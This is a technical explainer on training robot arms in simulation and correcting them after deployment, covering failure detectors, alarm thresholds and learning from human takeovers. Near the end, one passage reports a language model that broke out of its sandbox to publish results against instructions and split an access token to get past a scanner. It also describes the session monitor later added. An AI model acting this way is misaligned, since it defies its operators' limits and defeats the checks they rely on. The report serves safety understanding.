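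0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of attempts on the bench. If it needed only 20 steps, it would succeed in 82%, and with 200 steps in 13%. Most errors do less damage than this because they aren't fatal. An arm that can pick the plug up again, for example, loses only some time.

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent trained in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit, because the simulator may both overestimate the value of the policy the agent learns and underestimate the value of the best one.

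The error e in these formulas has to hold in every state. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version, credited to Kearns and Singh (2002), that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. A small enough average error therefore limits the drop if the engineer averages over the trained policy's own steps. Averaging over someone else's demonstrations doesn't give this limit, because a demonstrator would hardly ever push the plug through the corner of the rim.

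It follows from theory that a simulator can be accurate by an ordinary measure and still produce a policy that fails, which is the stronger reading of the claim. The robot experiments don't test this, because they don't measure the simulator's accuracy independently of the drop in success. Wang and colleagues, for instance, leave calibrating their simulator against real data to future work.

### Training across many simulated worlds

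Researchers who evolved robot controllers in simulation were already working on this problem in the 1990s. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, found that controllers transferred well to a small wheeled robot when the simulator had about as much noise as the real robot, and less well when it had much more or much less. Zagal, Ruiz-del-Solar and Vallejos (2004) used the differences between simulated and real performance to adjust both the simulator and the robot's behaviour.

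*Domain randomisation* extends the idea of adding noise. The program changes the simulator's properties between episodes, so the agent can't rely on any one version. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a robot arm to insert pegs. In each episode, the program picked new values for friction and the stiffness of the arm's control, and gave the arm a slightly wrong position for the hole. It also scaled the force readings up or down, and in some episodes switched them off.

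On the real arm, with a clearance of 0.02 mm, the policies trained with force readings succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts over four shapes of peg, compared with 45 of 80 for policies trained without them. The arm can use the readings to detect what the real contact is like, so it depends less on the position it was given. When Ma and colleagues deliberately gave the arm a hole position that was off by 2–3 mm, the policy with force readings still succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts, compared with 7 of 15 without them.

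This shows that a large drop is avoidable even for very tight fits. But the comparison varied the force readings and not the randomisation, so it doesn't show how much the randomisation contributed. Guo and colleagues warn that randomisation can make a policy too cautious, and that the policy can still fail when the real world differs from the simulation in a way nobody modelled. Varying the friction, for example, won't prepare the arm for a burr on the rim.

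### Fitting the simulator to real data

An engineer can instead make the simulator more like the bench. In *system identification*, the engineer measures the real system and adjusts the simulator's parameters to match. If it takes 3 newtons to slide the real plug and only 2 to slide the simulated one, the simulated friction is probably too low. Sometimes no setting fits, for example because the simulator treats a flexible part as rigid. The engineer can then train a *residual model*, a network that learns the difference between simulated and real outcomes and corrects the simulator's predictions.

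More real data helps most where the agent could exploit an error in the simulator. Dann and colleagues find such places by training a second agent whose reward is the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to reach the situations the simulator gets most wrong. They then collect real data in those situations and refit the simulator. In their experiments, this reduced the prediction error in the regions that matter for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained in the improved simulator came close to the best possible performance. However, they tested the method on a controlled two-dimensional problem, which is much easier to model than a plug scraping against a socket.

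### Adapting on the real robot

Wang and colleagues leave the simulator as it is and let the policy adjust during each attempt. In simulation, the policy receives six numbers that describe the contact, such as whether the part has touched anything, from which direction, and whether it is jamming. A second network learns to estimate these numbers from recent forces, movements and actions. On the real robot, where the true values are unavailable, the policy uses the estimates. CoRMA succeeded with the peg 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for FORGE.

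Guo and colleagues kept training the robot on the bench. Their program leaves the simulation-trained policy unchanged and trains a second policy to correct each of the first policy's moves. The second policy uses camera images and force readings but not the estimated position of the socket, so errors in that estimate don't affect its corrections. The program starts with 20 successful attempts by the original policy and adds new successful attempts that are faster than usual.

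After half an hour of practice with no demonstrations or takeovers, the combined policy succeeded in 95–100% of attempts on the ten tasks. HIL-SERL achieved comparable results in the same training time, but with 20 human demonstrations and frequent takeovers. For a task like the plug, a policy may therefore be able to recover from a drop in success on the bench without a teacher, if it still works most of the time and the robot can practise safely.

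### What is left for people

The method depends on those early successes. When Guo and colleagues gave another learning method, SERL, 20 successful attempts but no working policy to build on, it performed poorly after half an hour. If an arm trained in simulation never managed to insert a real plug, it would have little to learn from, and a technician might have to show it how to recover or correct its moves for it.

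People also supplied information that the robots didn't find for themselves. Ma and colleagues guided the arm by hand to record where each hole was. Guo and colleagues did the same to record the correct final position, and their program rewarded the robot for coming within 3 mm and 5° of it. With a plug that only makes contact in the last 2 mm, the robot would sometimes earn that reward without making contact. More practice would not reveal the mistake, so someone would have to check that the socket has power.

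## Correcting a policy after deployment

A robot arm that seats 98 out of 100 plugs in the simulator may seat only 60 on the bench. Its owners can put it to work with someone beside it and use what goes wrong to improve it, rather than retraining it in the simulator.

### From supervised trial to routine use

1. **Trial use.** The technician watches every insertion with a joystick and a stop button at hand, and a force limit protects the socket if she reacts too late. In the first 100 insertions, the arm seats 60 plugs without help.
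2. **Alarms.** The engineer uses recordings of the successful insertions to set up a program that warns her when an attempt starts to look unlike them.
3. **Takeover.** When the arm jams or the alarm sounds, she takes the controls and seats the plug. The program records which steps were hers and what the arm did just before.
4. **Diagnosis.** The engineer sorts the 40 failures. In 28, the plug caught on a burr. In eight, glare made the arm aim beside the socket, and in four the plug slipped from worn gripper pads.
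5. **Update.** The arm trains on her corrections at the burr. The camera gets a shade and the gripper gets new pads.
6. **Retest.** The arm works without help on sockets that played no part in the corrections, including some of the kind it could already handle.
7. **Less supervision.** If it passes, she does other work nearby and comes when the alarm sounds. If failures rise again, she goes back to watching.

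Diagnosis comes before the update because corrections can't fix every failure. If glare makes a plug 1 mm too far left look the same as one 1 mm too far right, the policy can't learn which way to move, however many corrections it gets. In *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), some of the failures that remained after retraining on human corrections were of this kind. The robot misjudged how a mug was turned or how deep its gripper sat on a cup.

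### What sets off an alarm

During training, a program can request help when a state is new, when its value estimates disagree or when the estimated risk is high. Alarms used after deployment rely on similar signals, but they usually have to work without examples of failure, because collecting those examples can damage equipment.

Unfamiliar input is easy to detect but, as in training, doesn't always mean the policy will fail. Another warning sign is inconsistent actions, which the program can detect by comparing the policy's current plan with the one it made a moment earlier, or by sampling several plans from the same state and comparing them. The program can also watch for a low predicted chance of success, which requires some model of how the task should go. FLOAT, the detector in ARMADA, measures how far the attempt so far is from the closest human demonstration.

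Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined unfamiliar input with uncertain actions in a detector called FIPER. It monitors policies that imitate demonstrations and can produce a different short plan each time they run. At each decision, it does the following:

1. It scores how unfamiliar the camera images are compared with successful runs, using the two-network novelty measure that some agents use to ask for advice.
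2. It draws a batch of plans from the policy and scores how scattered they are.
3. It adds up each score over the last few decisions, so that one odd image doesn't trigger a warning.
4. It raises the alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues measure scatter by *entropy* instead of variance, because entropy is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. Suppose the arm has to pass a cable clip, and half its plans go 10 mm to the left and half 10 mm to the right. Both routes are fine, and the entropy is only 1 bit, but the standard deviation is 10 mm. If the plans are spread evenly over the same 20 mm, some run straight into the clip, yet the standard deviation drops to about 6 mm, so an alarm based on variance would wrongly rate this case as safer. The entropy, with eight bins, rises to 3 bits.

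### Setting the threshold

A common method is *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from successful runs alone. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) recorded 19 successful runs of each task and used the highest score in any of them as that task's threshold. A new successful run causes a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds that threshold. If all 20 runs come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%. A false alarm rate of 1% would require 99 successful runs.

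Scores may be higher in some parts of a task than in others. The arm's scores might jump when the plug touches the rim, so a threshold high enough for that moment would be too high for the approach. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) therefore describes a threshold that follows the average score of normal runs over time, plus a margin. Its error rate is approximate because the method omits conformal prediction's correction for a small number of runs.

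The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only under the conditions of the recorded runs. It doesn't limit the share of failures that the detector misses, and measuring that share requires examples of failure. Detection time isn't enough to judge a detector either, because one that flags every run immediately has an excellent detection time but is useless, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out.

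### Missed failures and false alarms

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They changed objects or starting positions to cause failures. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. FIPER's accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier detectors. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. On average, its warnings came after 30% of the maximum episode length.

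These averages depend on how cautious the detector is. The first three columns below come from the study. The last two apply its rates to 100 insertions by the arm, assuming that a missed failure wastes five minutes and a false alarm wastes 40 seconds.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted | Time lost if the arm seats 60% | Time lost if the arm seats 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
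| Either score too high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 38 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Both scores too high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Both scores too high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 62 minutes | 17 minutes |

The best setting changes as the arm improves. At 60% success there are many failures to catch, so the sensitive threshold saves time. At 95%, the same threshold would catch four or five failures and interrupt 33 good insertions, so about seven in eight alarms would be false and the technician would probably start to ignore them. If a missed failure could injure someone or destroy expensive equipment, Römer and colleagues suggest sounding the alarm when either score is too high, but with a less sensitive threshold than the one in the top row. That version caught 93% of failures and interrupted 57% of successful runs.

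They had set the thresholds to allow false alarms on between 1% and 10% of successful runs, yet even the stricter threshold interrupted 16%, probably because many test runs took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also chose the length of the scoring window and the type of threshold based on how well each detector did on these same tests, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

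Newer detectors haven't removed the problem. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes a detector with thresholds based on 20 runs per task. It was 79% accurate on nine simulated tasks, and its warnings came 47% of the way through a run. Römer and colleagues used different tasks, so the figures don't show which detector is better.

Yu and colleagues report a much higher average for FLOAT, nearly 95% over four real tasks. But their detailed results show 80.2% for hanging a mug and 94.5% for pouring marbles, so the average could be at most 93.7%, even if the detector had been perfect on the other two tasks. They also describe two typical errors. FLOAT gave a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but then succeeded, and it responded late to a subtle early failure.

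### A separate policy for the corrections

The simplest way to update the arm's network is to keep training it on the technician's takeovers. But the network uses the same weights in every state, so a few hundred corrections at the rim can also change how the arm moves through free space, where it needed no correction. This is another case of catastrophic forgetting.

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) left the original policy unchanged and trained a second one to adjust it. The work covered four steps of assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting the leg into its hole and screwing it in.

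The original policy came from simulation, where a teacher policy first learned each task by reinforcement learning, with exact information about the objects. A student policy then learned to imitate 10,000 of the teacher's successful runs, using only what a real robot can sense, such as a cloud of 3D points from its cameras. The student controlled the joint positions directly, because the teacher's higher-level commands depend on the robot's exact mass and friction, which simulators get wrong.

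On the real robot, a person decided after each of the student's actions whether to step in, and did so about a fifth of the time. The program recorded the robot's position q before and after each correction and took the difference:

correction = q_after − q_before

A *residual policy* learned to predict this difference from the camera data and the original policy's action. A *gate* learned to predict whether the person would have stepped in at all. In use, the robot carries out

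action = original action + g × predicted correction

where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed.

Suppose the arm's original policy moves 1 mm forward at a burr, and the technician's corrections there usually add 2 mm back and 0.5 mm left. When the gate opens, the arm moves 1 mm back and 0.5 mm left. In free space the gate stays closed and the arm moves as it did before the update, so the arm can lose its old behavior only where the gate opens by mistake.

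The gate is separate because four out of five steps have no correction, so a single network trained on every step would learn to predict almost no correction. On the screwing task, the robot succeeded 85% of the time with the gate and 55% without it.

Jiang and colleagues collected 17 to 100 supervised runs per task, containing 58 to 489 corrections. They then tested every method 20 times on each task. In the table, "intervention-weighted regression" is a form of imitation that gives extra weight to the steps a human controlled. "Implicit Q-learning" is a reinforcement learning method for recorded data.

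| Method | Push | Grasp | Insert | Screw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSIC | 100% | 95% | 45% | 85% | 81% |
| *Simulation only* | | | | | |
| Direct transfer | 10% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Randomised simulation and altered data | 35% | 60% | 15% | 35% | 36% |
| *Simulation, then further training on real data* | | | | | |
| Behavioural cloning | 55% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0% | 0% | 25% | 65% | 23% |
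| HG-DAgger | 65% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 65% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| *Real demonstrations only* | | | | | |
| Behavioural cloning | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Behavioural cloning with memory | 40% | 0% | 5% | 25% | 18% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

TRANSIC's lead in average success rate is far too large to be luck. But on insertion, the task most like the plug, TRANSIC succeeded nine times and intervention-weighted regression eight times, which is no real difference. Insertion also took the most corrections. TRANSIC's success rate there rose from 20% with a quarter of the data to 45% with all of it and had not clearly levelled off, so more corrections might have helped.

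The results fit the explanation that retraining causes forgetting. With intervention-weighted regression, success at grasping fell from 65% with half of the corrections to 40% with all of them, below the policy's 60% before any corrections. TRANSIC's success at grasping rose each time corrections were added. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a single drop could be chance, but Jiang and colleagues saw early plateaus or declines on three of the four tasks.

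TRANSIC also widened the gap between simulation and reality on purpose, for example by sticking friction tape to the tabletop or fitting shorter gripper fingers. Across five such changes, its method had an average success rate of 77%, while intervention-weighted regression averaged 18%.

A person who decided when to apply the residual policy did no better than the gate, averaging 82%. During training in simulation, Jiang and colleagues had also used 59 matched pairs of simulated and real point clouds to make the student process both in the same way. This step mattered more, since the average fell from 81% to 55% without it. Corrections therefore worked best on a policy already carefully prepared for the real robot, and Jiang and colleagues note that the method needs to start from a simulated policy that performs reasonably well. Guo and colleagues' second policy, described in the previous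 section, had the same requirement, but it learned its corrections from practice and reward, so it didn't need a human operator.

### Retraining while the robot works

People may have to take over from a deployed robot every day, and an engineer may prefer to train one policy on all these takeovers rather than maintain a growing set of additions. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that does this. A person supervises the robot and steps in so that every task gets finished. Meanwhile, the system trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, which the robot uses in the next round.

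Sirius learns by imitation, but it gives each recorded step a weight that depends on who was in control:

weight = desired share of the training data / actual share

Human corrections always get a desired share of one half. The steps just before a takeover get a share of zero, because the person presumably stepped in to stop what the robot was doing. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's ordinary steps get the rest.

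Suppose the arm's data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% steps just before a takeover and 65% ordinary steps.

| Kind of step | Actual share | Desired share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Correction | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary robot step | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The few insertions a day that involve a burr can then influence the policy as much as thousands of smooth approaches. The original demonstrations remain in every round of training, which helps preserve the original skill. An arm trained in simulation has no demonstrations, but the engineer could use its successful simulated runs instead.

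Someone has to choose how many steps to discard before each takeover. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about two seconds to react, so they discarded 15 steps. The plug-seating arm takes 20 steps in two seconds. With a 20-step cutoff, a technician who took longer than that to react would leave some of the arm's mistakes in the data with a positive weight.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, they reported success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. Human workload also fell from round to round, but they measured it as the share of steps under human control, which leaves out the time spent watching. For the real tests, they tried five versions of each policy five times each, then ran 32 trials of the best one. Each task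 had a single operator, whose skill and tolerance for risk could have affected the results.

Storage also becomes a problem for a robot that works continuously. In a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg, Sirius collected more than 3,000 runs. When the memory could hold only 500, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the runs with the most interventions did worse. A day of runs that needed many interventions would therefore probably be more useful for training than a day of perfect insertions.

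Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π*0.6 model of November 2025 on corrections and the robot's own experience. The training method, RECAP, uses *advantage conditioning*. A value function estimates whether each short sequence of actions improved the robot's prospects, and the program labels the sequence as good or bad. The policy trains on good and bad sequences with their labels, and in use it always receives the label "good". It can therefore learn from both the arm's failed pushes and the technician's correction.

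According to *ROVE*, RECAP treats all human corrections as good, even clumsy ones. The ROVE method instead judges corrections by their estimated value. It had a higher average success rate than RECAP on the paper's two humanoid tasks, though ROVE's developers ran the comparison themselves.

They also trained the value function on videos of people doing the tasks. Without the videos, it scored a partly erased whiteboard too highly. Recordings of an electrician seating plugs by hand contain no robot actions to copy, but they could help the arm's value function recognise a plug that is only halfway in.

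### One person and several robots

Sirius needs a person for each robot. Yu and colleagues' ARMADA lets robots share operators. Each robot works on its own until the FLOAT alarm raises a warning, which adds a request to a queue. The first free operator takes the oldest request and controls that robot remotely.

By then, the robot may have made a mess that an operator can't fix remotely, such as spilling a cup of marbles on the table. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to its position at the latest moment when the FLOAT score was no more than a fifth of its current value, while a person restores the scene. If the plug jams with a score of 10, the arm goes back to where it was when the score was last 2 or less, perhaps just before the plug touched the rim. The person's correction then starts from a situation similar to those the policy was trained on.

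ARMADA also adjusts its alarm threshold as it runs. It moves the threshold a small step in one direction after a missed failure and in the other direction after a false alarm.

With ARMADA, average success rose by 25.9 percentage points over three rounds on four real tasks, more than four times the gain from Sirius in the same tests. The share of human control fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but ARMADA's share had more room to fall because rewinding made it higher at the start. When Yu and colleagues ran three towel-folding robots at once, they collected more than twice as much correction data as with one robot in the same time.

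Three robots is a small fleet, and false alarms probably limit its size. Suppose each arm attempts 180 insertions an hour, seats 95% of its plugs, and uses the stricter FIPER setting. Each arm will then raise about 34 alarms an hour, 27 of them false. If a technician spends 40 seconds on each alarm, one arm takes up nearly 23 minutes of her hour, so she can't keep up with three. If only 1% of good insertions set off an alarm, each arm would need her for about five and a half minutes an hour, and she could look after eight or nine with a little time to spare. Two arms will still sometimes need her at once, so each arm must be able to wait safely.

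The queue also doesn't eliminate physical work. Yu and colleagues still needed people to reset the scene by hand, and they describe rewinding as a temporary solution. An operator in another building could free a jammed plug with a joystick but couldn't pick one up from the floor.

### Retesting before people step back

A retest should show whether the update fixed the failures and whether it broke anything else. The engineer can run the arm on the sockets where it jammed, on new sockets with burrs, and on smooth sockets like those it could already handle. If it now seats 26 of 28 plugs in the old burred sockets but only 12 of 28 in the new ones, it has learned the old sockets rather than how to handle burrs. The alarm needs a retest too. If the update changed how the policy processes images, the old scores and thresholds no longer apply, and the engineer has to record new successful runs.

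OpenAI followed a similar sequence with a language model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using the model internally, with limited access and monitoring. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later.

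OpenAI paused access. Its staff built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to keep track of instructions over long tasks. They also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because each step could look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and in July 2026 it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since then.

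The engineer can reduce supervision of the arm in stages and set the condition for each stage in advance. The technician might stop watching every insertion after 59 unaided successes in a row on varied sockets, which is enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. She would then stay in the room for a week before covering several arms.

Once she responds only to alarms, nobody sees the failures that the alarm misses, and the log records them as successes. She can check one insertion in 50 at random, but if the arm fails 5% of the time and the alarm misses 28% of those failures, she would find a missed failure only about every two and a half working days. An electrical test after every insertion would detect any plug that hasn't made contact, but not a socket that the arm had scraped on the way in, so she would still need to inspect some insertions by eye.
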